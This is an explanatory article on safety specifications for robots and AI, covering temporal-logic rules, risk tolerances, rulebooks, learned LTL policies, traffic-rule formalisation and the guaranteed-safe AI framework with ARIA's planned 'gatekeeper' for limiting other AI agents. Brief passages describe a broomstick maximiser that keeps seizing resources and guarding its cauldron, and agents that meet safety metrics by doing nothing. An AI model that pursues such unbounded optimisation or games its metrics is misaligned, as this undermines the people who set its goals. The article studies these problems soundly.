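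Unlike the other requirements in this section, this is an ordinary LTL formula. Engineers who disagree about how reliable the light is will still agree on which traces satisfy the formula. But the robot can satisfy it by parking where it keeps the light red forever. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019) report in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* that tools often produce such strategies. To prevent this, they require that the system always leave the environment able to do its part, which is a modal requirement. If Anna thinks the light runs on a timer and Ben thinks a sensor controls it, they will disagree about whether the parked robot has violated this requirement.

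*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) describes a guideline that avoids this problem. The designer should use only assumptions that the environment can fulfil whatever the system does. Engineers can check this once, under every model on their list, before they adopt the rule, and verdicts then depend only on the trace.

### Using a stricter trace rule

The engineers can replace "always able to return" with "never go through the door without the key", written G(door → key). If the key opens the door from inside in both models and the robot can't lose it, the robot can always return on any trip that follows this rule. Anna and Ben then agree on every verdict, and any disagreement about the world affects only the risk.

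The rule also forbids some harmless trips. Suppose 40 of every 100 deliveries go to the storeroom and somebody else has the key during 10 of them. The rule blocks those 10. Someone who gives the lock a probability of w expects 10(1 − w) of these bans to be needless, which is 9.5 for w = 0.05 and 1 for w = 0.9. The number of needless bans grows with the number of models. If ten engineers each suspect a different door, a rule that satisfies all of them bars a robot without keys from ten doors, and each engineer considers nine of the bans needless.

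A different trace rule, G(door → F base), requires the robot to return to base after entering. It permits entry without the key, and if the robot enters and tries to leave, Anna puts the risk of a violation at 0 and Ben puts it at 1. The rule doesn't restrict a robot that already returns to base after each delivery. But the robot violates it only once it is stuck, so the engineers still have to agree on whether to let it in.

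The substitute should be more than a list of forbidden places. In an example from Moldovan and Abbeel, a reasonably safe plan and a plan that is certain to reach a dead end go through the same state. A trace rule can distinguish such plans if its propositions record the robot's actions.

Other requirements are harder to replace. The rule "always take the long route" keeps the robot's load secret in every model, but it adds five minutes to each trip that could have used the short one. Replacing a requirement about harm with "never touch anyone" would stop a rescue robot from doing its job.

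### Fixing a reference model

Alternatively, the rule can include its own model. It might state that the robot counts as able to return exactly when the building plan of 1 March shows a way back. "Able to return" is then a label that anyone can look up, and "always able to return" becomes a trace formula. Anna and Ben use the plan to reach verdicts and their own models to estimate probabilities, so they again disagree only about risk. Rules about harm can include a model too. The manufacturer's ten seconds is a convention about drivers, and rules on safe driving distance contain similar assumptions about braking.

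If the plan omits the lock, a robot stuck in the storeroom has still followed the rule. Ben will object to the plan before the robot enters, so a disagreement about the world becomes one about what the rule should contain. Correcting the plan later changes the standard, and the engineers have to decide whether the correction applies to earlier trips.

### Sharing only the wording

Anna and Ben can also keep the original requirement and accept that whether a trip meets it depends on both the trace and the world model. They can then disagree about whether the same completed trip met the requirement, as well as about the risk.

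A planner can still work with this by adding the true model to the state as a hidden part that never changes. "Able to return" then becomes an ordinary proposition that nobody can observe directly. If the lock has probability w, a robot that parks in the storeroom without a key has a risk of w. The earlier bound on how much two people's average risks can differ still holds, because it requires only that the risk under each model lie between 0 and 1.

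How much this matters depends on whether evidence can settle the dispute. Somebody can test the door while a colleague waits outside with the key, and Anna and Ben will then agree about all the earlier trips too. There may be no such test for harm, because causal models that fit the same data can imply different things about what would have happened. Somebody, such as a court or a standards body, must therefore choose the causal model for a rule against causing harm.

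## What does a yes-or-no verdict leave out?

Even a rule that anyone can check from the trace alone may be a poor guide to action, because it sorts trips into only two groups. Suppose one robot puts a wheel over the edge of the path for a second, and another slides into the road and causes a crash. If h covers both events, both trips violate the rule (¬h) U g, and the rule does not distinguish between them.

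Once the robot has slipped, the trip is already unacceptable, so a planner that minimises only the risk of an unacceptable trip ranks waiting for help no higher than driving on through the traffic.

The simplest remedy is to write several rules, each with its own tolerance. The engineers could allow a wheel over the edge on 5% of trips but a crash on only one trip in 100,000. After a slip, the robot hasn't yet broken the rule against crashes, so it still has a reason to avoid the traffic. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a version for whole societies, a "societal risk curve" that limits how many harmful events of each size may happen per year. Each verdict is still yes or no, and reaching it doesn't require a world model. But crashes can happen at any speed, and a short list of rules can only sort them into a few grades.

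### A margin instead of a verdict

Signal temporal logic (STL) gives each trace a number. Its basic statements compare a measurement with a threshold, and its temporal operators carry time limits. Jones, Aksaray and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning*, use a version in which time advances in steps. The margin, which they call the robustness degree, is positive if the trace satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. These are the rules for computing it:

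| Formula | Margin |
|---|---|
| f < d | d − f, for the current value of f |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of the two margins |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of the two margins |
| G φ | the smallest margin of φ at any moment in the interval |
| F φ | the largest margin of φ at any moment in the interval |
| φ U ψ | for each moment i in the interval, the smaller of ψ's margin at i and φ's lowest margin before i; then the largest of these values |

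Let "edge" be the robot's distance from the edge of the path in metres, which is negative once the robot is over it, and let "desk" be its distance from the desk. The rule (edge > 0) U (desk < 1), with a limit of 3 minutes, requires the robot to get within a metre of the desk and to stay on the path until then. Here is one trip:

| Minute i | edge | desk | Margin of "desk < 1" | Lowest edge before i | Smaller of the two |
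|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 30 | −29 | none | −29 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 20 | −19 | 2.0 | −19 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 10 | −9 | 0.8 | −9 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The largest number in the last column is 0.3, so the trip satisfies the rule with a margin of 30 cm, which is how close the robot came to the edge. If it had been 10 cm over the edge at minute 2, the margin would have been −0.1, and if it had been 3 metres over, −3.

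The calculation uses only the trace, so engineers with different world models get the same margin for the same trip. But they also have to agree on units, because the margin depends on them. In *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Kapoor, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh (2020) balance a pole on a cart under the rule that the cart must stay within 0.1 of the centre and the pole within 12° of upright. The margin is the smaller of two numbers, the distance the cart has left before it breaks the rule and the angle the pole has left. With the cart at the centre and the pole tilted by 10°, the yes-or-no verdict is the same in either unit, but the margin is 0.1 if the angle is in degrees and 0.035 if it is in radians.

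The margin also doesn't measure how long a breach lasts. A robot that is 10 cm over the edge for one minute gets the same −0.1 as one that is 10 cm over for the whole drive.

### Maximising the margin or the probability

For a learning agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities, Jones and colleagues compared maximising the probability of satisfying the formula with maximising the average margin. In the first task, a simulated robot had to reach a blue region within 20 time units and then briefly stay out of blue regions. In the second, it had to visit a blue and a green region every 4 time units.

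| Task | Training episodes | Goal | Runs that satisfied the rule | Mean margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach blue | 300 | probability | 100% | 0.23 |
| Reach blue | 300 | margin | 100% | 0.26 |
| Alternate | 1,200 | probability | 0% | −0.64 |
| Alternate | 1,200 | margin | 100% | 0.11 |

Jones and colleagues attribute the 0% to limited training. With unlimited training, an agent that maximises the probability of success should succeed at least as often as any other. A run that almost alternates correctly gets no reward under the first goal, so the agent searches at random until it happens to succeed. Under the second goal, such a run gets partial credit, so the agent can improve step by step.

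This early result from two small simulations shows that the margin can speed up learning, but not that it is the better standard. Five years later, Kapoor and colleagues wrote that using the margin as a reward often scales badly, especially for tasks with long horizons or several stages. Their alternative trains a neural network to predict the next state. It then searches for the sequence of actions whose predicted run has the largest margin, carries out the first action, and plans again. In their tests, it kept the pole up for the full 200 steps. As with yes-or-no rules, only the choice of action depends on a world model.

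The average margin has the same weakness as expected cost when used as a standard. Suppose route A always passes 0.1 metres from the edge, while route B stays 2 metres away on 90% of trips and takes the robot 1 metre over the edge on the other 10%. B has the higher average margin, 1.7 metres against 0.1, but only A is acceptable if the tolerated probability of going over the edge is 0.05. Jones and colleagues prove that maximising the average margin also maximises the probability of success for some "eventually" formulas, but they assume that the margin closely follows how near the agent is to success. A designer can avoid this conflict between average margin and risk by keeping the limit on risk and using the margin only to train the agent or to choose among permitted plans.

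### When every plan breaks a rule

If no plan stays within the tolerance, a planner can still pick the one with the lowest risk. This doesn't help when a violation is certain. Suppose a van blocks the path, and the robot must stay off the road, stay off the grass and arrive on time. It has three options:

| Plan | Minutes on the road | Minutes on the grass | Minutes late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive round on the road | 1 | 0 | 0 |
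| Drive round on the grass | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Wait for the van to leave | 0 | 0 | 40 |

Each plan has a risk of 1 under the combined rule, so risk can't be used to choose between them. Minimum-violation planning ranks the rules by importance and compares plans on the most important rule first, using the next rule only to break ties. The robot waits if the order is road, grass, lateness, but drives over the grass if lateness comes before grass. If each action has a certain outcome and violations add up along the way, an ordinary shortest-path algorithm can find the best plan by comparing lists of violations, one entry per rule, instead of single numbers.

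*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) generalises this for self-driving cars. It treats no outcome as infeasible, because a car that can't avoid every bad outcome still has to choose the least bad one. A rule in this framework is a function r that assigns each complete run a number, with 0 for full compliance and larger numbers for worse violations. A run covers the movements of everyone on the scene, not only the car's.

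The designer has to choose the function. Censi and colleagues suggest two ways to grade violations of a 45 km/h speed limit: the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the largest excess. A car that drives at 50 km/h for 10 seconds scores 10 on the first measure and 50 on the second. A car that drives at 90 km/h for 2 seconds scores 2 and 90. The two measures rank the cars in opposite order, and facts about traffic can't determine which measure is right.

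A rulebook is a set of such rules with an order of priority that may be incomplete. Run x is at least as good as run y if, for every rule on which x does worse, there is a higher-priority rule on which x does better. In one example, a car comes up behind an obstacle:

| Run | Blocked | Leaves its lane | Passes too close |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: stops behind the obstacle | yes | no | no clearance |
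| b: squeezes past | no | no | yes |
| c: swings out | no | yes | no |

If the rule against getting blocked has the highest priority and the other two are unranked, b and c both beat a, but neither beats the other. A manufacturer can then select b by putting lane keeping above clearance, or c by doing the opposite. Censi and colleagues prove that a designer can add a missing priority, merge rules of equal rank into one score, or add a new rule below all the others without reversing any existing strict preference. Several countries could therefore share a basic rulebook and each add its own details.

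People with different world models rank completed runs in the same way as long as each rule uses only what happened. One of the paper's experiments uses a rule that also depends on a model. Two vehicles appear 12 metres ahead of a car that is travelling at 9.5 metres per second and may brake at no more than 3.5 metres per second squared. It needs 12.9 metres to stop, so it can't avoid a collision. The planner scores each collision by the car's expected speed on impact, which it calculates from a model of braking. If all collisions count equally, the car swerves into the opposite lane, where it has more room to slow down. If avoiding collisions that are the car's fault takes priority over avoiding those that others cause, it stays in its lane. For a completed run, the measured speed could replace the expected one. Deciding who was at fault may be harder, because it can require the same kind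 of causal model as deciding who caused harm.

If staying off the grass has strict priority over being on time, the robot would wait for days to avoid one second on the grass. Merging the two rules into one score avoids this. For instance, if a minute on the grass counts as much as 10 minutes of delay, driving over the grass might count as 20 minutes of delay and waiting as 40, so the robot would drive over the grass.

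Strict priorities also work badly with probabilities. A rulebook ranks runs, but a planner chooses between policies that could each lead to many runs. If the planner first minimises the probability of entering the hazard and considers the delivery only to break ties, the robot never leaves the depot when both routes carry any risk. The designer still needs to set a tolerance for each level, below which the planner can move on to the next rule.

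### Exceptions and broken duties

Laws and social rules often have exceptions. If a traffic code forbids crossing a double line except to pass an obstacle, a designer can put the exception into the formula: G(¬obstacle → ¬cross). Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni (2022) automate this step in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They write the norms in defeasible deontic logic, a logic of duties in which one norm can override another. Their program uses a theorem prover to check whether each combination of propositions breaks a duty in force, then writes an LTL formula that forbids all the combinations that do. With 20 propositions there are about a million combinations, but the program has to run only once, before training.

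Such a formula describes the traces that comply with a duty, but Neufeld and colleagues prove that no LTL formula can represent the duty itself. The negation of a duty is a permission, and no trace can violate a permission. A trace that complies with the duty would therefore have to satisfy both the formula and its negation, which is impossible.

Some duties apply only after the agent has broken another one. In philosophy's standard example, the "gentle murder", you must not kill, but if you do, you must kill gently. LTL offers two ways to define compliance, and Neufeld and colleagues show that each leaves one of the duties with no effect. Full compliance means keeping every duty. The second duty never applies to an agent that never kills, so removing it changes nothing. Weak compliance also accepts traces that break the first duty but keep the second. With a few exceptions, the first duty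 then makes no difference, and an agent that kills gently counts as compliant.

Neufeld and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a merchant collects wood and ore and carries them to a market. The merchant must keep out of areas with bandits, but if it enters one, it must negotiate by handing over its goods. Under full compliance, it can't leave home, because every way out leads through a dangerous area. Under weak compliance, its best path leads through both dangerous areas, although it could have avoided one of them. An earlier system by the same group, which filters the agent's actions with a theorem prover at every step, produced the intended behaviour. The group picked the best paths under the LTL formulas by hand because their shielding software wasn't ready, so the case study shows what the formulas permit but not how well an agent learns under them.

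The difficulty comes from having three kinds of outcome and only two verdicts. Suppose the delivery robot must stay out of the hazard and, if it does enter, must stop at the next moment:

| Trip | G ¬h | G(h → X stopped) | Full compliance | Weak compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hazard | kept | kept | acceptable | acceptable |
| Enters and stops | broken | kept | unacceptable | acceptable |
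| Enters and drives on | broken | broken | unacceptable | unacceptable |

A rulebook that ranks G ¬h above the second rule puts the three trips in the right order. The engineers could also keep yes-or-no verdicts and set two tolerances, such as 5% for entering the hazard and 0.1% for entering and driving on. With either solution, the judgement depends only on the trace. With the rule "enter a dangerous area only if there is no other way", it would also depend on the map, since people with different maps would disagree about whether there was another way. With a ranking or two tolerances, only the planner has to decide that.

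### Who sets the tolerance, and for how many trips?

Censi and colleagues argue that the ranking of the important safety and liability rules should come from regulations, after an informed public debate, and not from engineers. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise say that collective deliberation should ideally determine the acceptable level of risk. A formula with an explicit δ gives the public something definite to debate, but the number means little until people know what it applies to. For example, with a tolerance of 0.01 per trip, the probability of at least one violation over 100 independent trips can reach 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

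| Tolerance per trip | Probability of a violation in 100 independent trips | Average number of violations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.994 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.095 | 0.1 |
| 0.0005 | 0.049 | 0.05 |

A city that wants at most a 5% chance of any violation in 100 trips must set δ, the allowed probability of a violation, at about 0.0005 per trip. If it sets δ per run without defining a run, an operator can loosen the standard by splitting one long run into ten short ones.

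The middle column assumes that violations on different trips are independent, which is often false. If a single hidden fault caused every violation, a risk of 0.01 per trip could mean a 1% chance that all 100 trips go wrong and a 99% chance that none do, though the average number of violations would still be 1. Uncertainty about the world model has a similar effect. Someone who gives M1 a weight of 0.9 permits the short route, but should expect about 3 violations in 100 trips if M1 is true and 14 if M2 is.

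Engineers may disagree about the tolerance δ only because they disagree about the world. With δ = 0.025, an engineer who believes M1 finds no acceptable route, because the risks are 0.0297 and 0.05. An engineer who believes M2 can send the robot the long way at a risk of 0.02. The first engineer therefore has a reason to ask for a higher δ that the second doesn't share, even if both care equally about safety. They can reduce this problem by agreeing on δ before calculating any risks.

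### Does a planner that minimises risk ever stop?

Yes-or-no verdicts may have an advantage over graded scores. Dalrymple and colleagues rule out specifications with no upper limit, such as "make as many deliveries as possible". They want specifications that can be completely satisfied, because this relieves the pressure to keep optimising.

A single trace can satisfy (¬h) U g completely, but a policy usually leaves some risk of violating it, which a planner can keep trying to reduce. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* gives the example of an enchanted broomstick that has to fill a cauldron by a certain time. Its utility is 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full and can never be higher. A broomstick that maximises expected utility still gains from anything that raises the probability of a full cauldron from 0.99 to 0.999, such as adding more water or guarding the cauldron.

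The delivery robot has the same problem. Suppose its route has a risk of 0.02, and each minute of checking the ice beforehand halves that risk. After n checks, the risk is 0.02/2ⁿ, so one more check is always better. But a robot that checks forever never arrives, and then the risk is 1. No best plan exists, and a planner that only minimises risk has no point at which to send the robot off. With a 20-minute deadline and an 8-minute route, the robot would spend all 12 spare minutes on checks. A deadline limits time but not other resources, so the planner might also send ten more robots to help check.

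With a tolerance of δ = 0.001, five checks are enough, since 0.02/2⁵ is about 0.0006. But a planner that may return any plan within the tolerance could also choose a hundred checks. To make it stop at five, the designer must also give it an objective, such as minimising the total time.

The second objective can also lead the planner to extremes. The fastest plan under M2 in the earlier example had a risk of exactly 0.05, because the planner used all the permitted risk to gain speed. Similarly, if the second objective is to make as many deliveries as possible, the planner has no reason to stop making them. *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* describes a project that avoids utility functions and states goals as constraints, called aspirations, to prevent extreme actions. For the robot, a constraint might be "between 20 and 25 deliveries a day". This removes the incentive to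 make a 26th delivery, but an extreme plan can still meet the constraint, so it also matters how the planner chooses among the plans that do.

With an uncapped STL margin, a robot again has a reason to keep optimising, because it scores higher at 3 metres from the edge than at 2. Rulebooks avoid this for completed runs, since a fully compliant run scores 0, the best possible score. Before a run, however, the expected violation is usually above 0 and more checks can still reduce it, so the designer has to decide what level is acceptable.

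## Has it worked outside small planning problems?

The linear program for the delivery robot requires a list of every state. A robot that steers by lidar, which measures distances with laser light, can be in infinitely many states, so researchers train neural networks to choose its actions. Most of the evidence from larger problems concerns such networks, and nearly all of it comes from simulation. Road traffic provides a different kind of evidence, because the rules already exist and someone has to translate them into formulas.

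### One policy for many formulas

Most of the learners described so far learn a policy for one formula, so changing the formula means training the agent again. In *DEEPLTL*, Jackermeier and Abate (2024) train a single policy that takes the task as an input. In each training episode, the agent gets a random list of steps, such as "reach blue while avoiding yellow, then reach green". It earns +1 for completing the list and −1 for touching something it should avoid.

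When a user later supplies a new formula, a program builds the automaton, finds the paths through it that satisfy the formula, and turns each path into a list of steps. A second network, trained alongside the policy, estimates how well the policy would do on each list, and the agent follows the list with the highest estimate. For "reach green or yellow, and never enter blue", the agent can head for yellow if a blue zone lies in front of the green one.

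The method was tested on sixteen complex formulas in three simulated environments. LetterWorld is a 7 × 7 grid with letters in random places, ZoneEnv has a robot driving among randomly placed coloured zones, and FlatWorld has regions that can overlap. The method's success rate was between 86% and 100% on every formula. Two earlier methods, LTL2Action and GCRL-LTL, matched it on a few formulas but fell to 7% and 0% on others.

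The agent can still weigh the −1 penalty against success. *One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) instead treats the things to avoid as a constraint. Its method, GenZ-LTL, estimates the worst violation the policy would reach from the current state, and training adjusts the penalty for each state until this estimate is acceptable. The agent also pursues only one subgoal at a time, so in ZoneEnv the program can reduce the lidar readings to the distances to whatever the agent must reach and whatever it must avoid. The policy then doesn't have to handle individual colours.

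| Formulas | DeepLTL: success | DeepLTL: violation | GenZ-LTL: success | GenZ-LTL: violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld, from the DeepLTL paper | 87% | 0% | 98% | 0% |
| LetterWorld, more complex | 76% | 1% | 95% | 0% |
| ZoneEnv, from the DeepLTL paper | 91% | 4% | 99% | 1% |
| ZoneEnv, more complex | 87% | 3% | 98% | 1% |

These figures from Guo and colleagues are averages over four formulas per row. The remaining runs ended without success or violation, as when the robot never leaves the depot, and would also count as failures under a rule with a deadline.

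In the DeepLTL paper, Jackermeier and Abate report success rates of 97% to 100% on the LetterWorld formulas, but Guo and colleagues measured 81% to 91% for DeepLTL on four of the same formulas. Guo and colleagues always took the policy's most probable action, whereas Jackermeier and Abate sampled actions from the policy's probabilities, which may explain part of the gap. Comparisons with another group's method therefore deserve some caution.

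Endless tasks were harder. One formula required the robot to keep visiting blue and green forever and never to enter yellow or magenta. In runs ten times as long as those in training, DeepLTL entered a forbidden colour in 39% of runs and GenZ-LTL in 7%. If each tenth of a run carries the same independent risk, 7% overall corresponds to about 0.7% per tenth. GenZ-LTL would therefore miss a tolerance of δ = 0.05 on the long runs but meet it on runs of training length.

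An agent also can't tell from a formula alone which of its options are possible in a given world. Guo and colleagues tested the task "avoid yellow until you are in blue and green at once, or in magenta" on maps where blue and green never overlapped. The other methods often got stuck looking for the overlap, while GenZ-LTL stopped looking after a time limit and went to magenta. If GenZ-LTL runs out of alternatives, it reports failure, but this doesn't prove that the task was impossible.

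### When one step spoils the next

Pursuing one step at a time is risky if an early step can make a later one impossible. In *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026) changed ZoneEnv so that all green zones vanish once the robot enters a purple one. On three tasks where the agent had to take this into account, GenZ-LTL succeeded on 49% to 65% of runs and DeepLTL on 78% to 89%. Their new method, StructLTL, reached 92% to 94%. It gives the policy the later steps as well as the current one, and describes each step with a short logical formula instead of a list of all the combinations of propositions that would satisfy it.

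The shorter description matters when many propositions can be true together. In a simulated warehouse, StructLTL succeeded 95% of the time on a task that required picking up a crate and not putting it down before reaching region B. GenZ-LTL's lidar reduction doesn't work in the warehouse, and a version of GenZ-LTL without it succeeded 6% of the time.

Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026), in *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*, give an even simpler example of the danger. An agent must fetch a parcel and then either a hammer or a wrench. Each of two rooms has a parcel, but only one has the right tool, and the conveyor belts into the rooms run one way. An agent that considers only "fetch a parcel" can succeed at most half the time.

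SemLTL mainly addresses the size of the automaton. DeepLTL has to build the whole automaton and search its paths before the first action. On one family of LetterWorld tasks, with an average of 1,072 automaton states, DeepLTL hadn't chosen an action after ten minutes. SemLTL builds each state only when the agent reaches it. It built about seven states per run on these tasks and succeeded in 91% of runs. On a similar family of tasks in ZoneEnv, it succeeded in 79%.

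To do this, SemLTL has to describe each state to the policy without looking at the rest of the automaton, so it labels the state with the formula that remains to be satisfied. For example, "eventually red, and eventually always yellow" is written F r ∧ F G y, and once the robot has visited red, only F G y remains. The program treats each temporal part as a yes-or-no variable and calculates the fraction of combinations that make the formula true. This fraction is 1 in 4 before red and 1 in 2 afterwards, which signals to the policy that visiting red is progress. The fraction is only an approximation, since "eventually red and never red" also scores 1 in 4 even though nothing can satisfy it.

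All these methods assume the labelling is known. Abate and colleagues leave robots with unknown labels to future work. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) addresses that problem, and found only one earlier method to compare with. *SpecMAGIC* (2026) extends the approach to teams of agents that must coordinate under formulas they did not see in training.

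### Robots with a constraint on the worst moment

Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025), in *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, go back to training one policy per formula, but with robots that are harder to control. For each action, their method, ACQL, learns to estimate the expected reward and the lowest safety margin over the rest of the run. The agent picks the action with the highest expected reward among those whose estimated margin is above zero. It also learns from failed attempts by treating whatever it reached as if it had been the goal.

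The table gives the success rates on the three tasks with an unsafe region, for a simple point-shaped robot, a quadcopter and a four-legged robot, all simulated.

| Task | Point | Quadcopter | Four legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal and never enter the region | 100% | 95% | 85% |
| Avoid the region until the first goal, then reach another | 60% | 97.5% | 87.5% |
| Go back and forth between two goals and never enter the region | 62.5% | 82.5% | 77.5% |

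The two comparison methods never got above 15% on these tasks. One ended the run when the robot entered the region, and the other subtracted 1,000 points for each unsafe step.

The most useful result for choosing a safety measure comes from a variant of ACQL in which Manganaris and colleagues replaced the lowest margin with the usual expected sum of costs. They tried four different limits, and even with the best one, success on the tasks with unsafe regions fell from 75% to 5%. They argue that predicting whether a run ever becomes unsafe is easier than predicting a long sum. The lowest margin was therefore easier to learn in this test, and it is also closer to what designers want.

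However, the constraint is still on an average, since it requires the expected value of the lowest margin to be above zero. As with the average margin in signal temporal logic, a policy can satisfy the constraint and still exceed the tolerance, so a designer would have to check the risk separately.

They also trained a policy for a robot arm that had to reach three points in a storage cabinet without hitting the walls or the table. The policy succeeded in all 16 simulated runs, which is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 17%. They then used it on the real arm. The simulated cabinet had exactly the same geometry as the real one, and they list mismatches between simulation and reality among the open problems.

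### Does any guarantee survive?

There are theorems behind some of these methods, but they don't cover the trained networks. Jackermeier and Abate give a bound for a reward that discounts only the visits to accepting states of the automaton, and not the time between them. The policy that is best for this reward has a success probability within

2 · log(1/γ) · O

of the highest achievable, where O is the largest number of accepting visits that any policy can expect on its failed runs. With γ = 0.99 and O = 5, the loss is at most 0.10. But the bound applies to the best policy, and training need not find it. They also chose to discount every step in their experiments, because they wanted the agent to finish quickly, and they acknowledge that the result may not have the highest probability of success. It is the choice between the quick action and the patient one again, and an engineer who cares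 only about δ would choose differently.

ACQL's estimates provably converge to the right values, and the resulting policy is then safe if safety is possible. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions and endless training, so it does not cover the experiments, in which the robots have continuous positions and speeds.

That leaves testing as a way to bound the risk. If GenZ-LTL had no violations in the 500 runs behind one of its 0% entries, we could be 95% confident that the risk is below about 0.6%. But those runs come from five separately trained policies, and a customer gets only one. A hundred clean runs of one policy show only that its risk is below about 3%. Confirming the limit of 0.0005 per trip from the city example would take about 6,000 clean runs.

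These figures apply to the simulator. When Guo and colleagues made the zones larger or more numerous, every method, including theirs, performed worse. A user can change the formula without retraining the policy, but the policy's knowledge of the world is stored in its weights. Two engineers who disagree about the ice can therefore give the same formula to the same policy, but each will want to test it in a different simulator.

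An agent can also achieve a low violation rate by doing nothing. *MANIGUARD* (2026), a benchmark for robots that handle objects, includes the task of closing a jar and carrying it to a target without letting it fall to the floor. A robot that never touches the jar will never drop it, so the benchmark also reports violations among only the runs in which the robot engaged with the task. Weak policies tended to break the rules at first contact, while stronger ones tended to break them later, partway through the manipulation.

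*Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) turns the violations detected by the monitor into penalties and adjusts their weight during training. It reports consistently fewer violations in coloured-zone tasks and in CARLA, a driving simulator. This is an improvement in training, but a tolerance must set a numerical limit on violations.

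### Traffic law as formulas

Road traffic is the most complete example of engineers formalising rules that people wrote for themselves. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020) translated German motorway rules into a temporal logic with time limits. The statute alone was not precise enough, so they also used the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and court decisions. They then checked the formulas against recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles.

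A simplified version of one rule is

G((behind ∧ ¬recent_cut_in) → safe_gap),

One example from driving is the rule "whenever you are behind another car that has not just cut in, keep a safe gap". The exception is needed because a driver can't be blamed for a gap that another driver has just closed. A program can check a recording of driving against this rule without a model of how people drive.

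Testing the formulas on recorded traffic can show that they work on real data and which drivers break them. It can't measure the risk for a self-driving car, which would meet different situations and cause different reactions. If the program marks half of all drivers as offenders, a lawyer has to look at the cases to decide whether the drivers or the formula is at fault.

The difficult part of the rule is "safe_gap". German law requires a gap that normally lets the driver stop behind the car in front even if it brakes suddenly. On nearly every trip the car in front doesn't brake suddenly, so the trace doesn't show whether the driver behind could have stopped if it had.

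### A world model inside the rule

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, replace "could stop" with a formula. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, is meant to ensure that a car that follows it never causes an accident, although other cars may still hit it. For two cars travelling in the same direction, the smallest safe gap is

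d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative. Here v is the speed of the rear car, u is the speed of the front car, and ρ is the reaction time of the rear car. The formula supposes the worst. During the reaction time, the rear car accelerates at its maximum rate a, which accounts for the first two terms. It then brakes at b, the least braking that the rule expects of it, and the third term is the distance it needs to stop. The last term is the distance that the front car covers if it brakes as hard as possible, at B.

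Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a = 3 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s².

| | ρ = 0.5 s | ρ = 1 s |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car, during the reaction time | 10.4 m | 21.5 m |
| Rear car, while braking | 57.8 m | 66.1 m |
| Front car, while braking | 25 m | 25 m |
| Required gap | 43 m | 63 m |

A 50-metre gap is lawful if the rule assumes a reaction time ρ of half a second, but unlawful if it assumes a full second. Anna and Ben can agree on both cars' positions and speeds and still reach opposite verdicts if each uses a personal estimate of ρ. The other assumptions can also change the verdict. If the rule assumes the rear car will brake at 6 m/s² or more, the required gap for ρ = 1 s falls from 63 to 41 metres, so 50 metres is enough.

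The remedy is the one that worked for the building plan. If a regulator writes ρ, a, b and B into the rule, anyone can compute the label "safe_gap" from a recording, and Anna and Ben have to agree on it. They can still disagree about whether obeying the rule prevents crashes. Suppose the rule sets the reaction time at 0.5 seconds and a car obeys it by keeping a gap of exactly 43 metres, but the car's real reaction time is 1 second. Even if the car only holds its speed during that second, it needs 45 metres, so it hits the car in front.

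The regulator has to choose numbers for the whole fleet, and that choice depends partly on facts about the world and partly on value judgements. A cautious b makes every gap longer and uses up road space, but a generous one permits crashes on wet days. The regulator could vary the numbers with the weather, but would then have to define "wet", and cars would need a sensor to detect it.

### From sentences to formulas

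Few regulators write temporal logic, so someone has to translate their rules into it. Jackermeier and Abate cite two studies from 2023 as evidence that programs can now automatically translate many natural-language instructions into temporal logic. Safety rules are harder than instructions because an error may stay hidden until the rare event the rule was written for, whereas a user who asks for "blue, then green" can watch the robot and notice a mistake.

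A translation can also be a valid formula but have the wrong meaning. A language model may translate "Reach the desk without getting into the hazard" as (¬h) U g, which allows the robot to enter the hazard after reaching the desk, or as F g ∧ G ¬h, which doesn't. A program can compare the formulas' automata to find a trip that only one of them allows, and a reviewer who can't read the formulas can choose between them by judging whether that trip is acceptable. This only finds differences between the candidates. If they all omit the exception for cars that have just cut in, comparing them won't reveal the omission.

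### Guarantees for AI in general

Dalrymple and colleagues propose extending this approach to powerful AI systems. In their framework, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Other people can check the proof without trusting whoever built the system.

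For the delivery robot, the world model is M2, the specification is the formula together with δ, and the proof is the calculation that the long route has a risk of 0.02. The learned policies above have a simulator and a formula, but they have a few hundred test runs instead of a proof.

Dalrymple and colleagues also state that the specification is expressed in terms of the world model. For (¬h) U g, the model only needs states to which the labels g and h can apply. The meaning of "always able to return" or "never cause harm" depends more heavily on the model, so two teams with different world models may be proving different things under the same name. The framework allows both kinds of specification, so a reader of a proof should check which kind it uses.

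ARIA, a British research funding agency, based its Safeguarded AI programme on these ideas. In 2024, it planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to assess and limit the risks of other AI agents. Jackermeier and Abate list an ARIA project among their funders.

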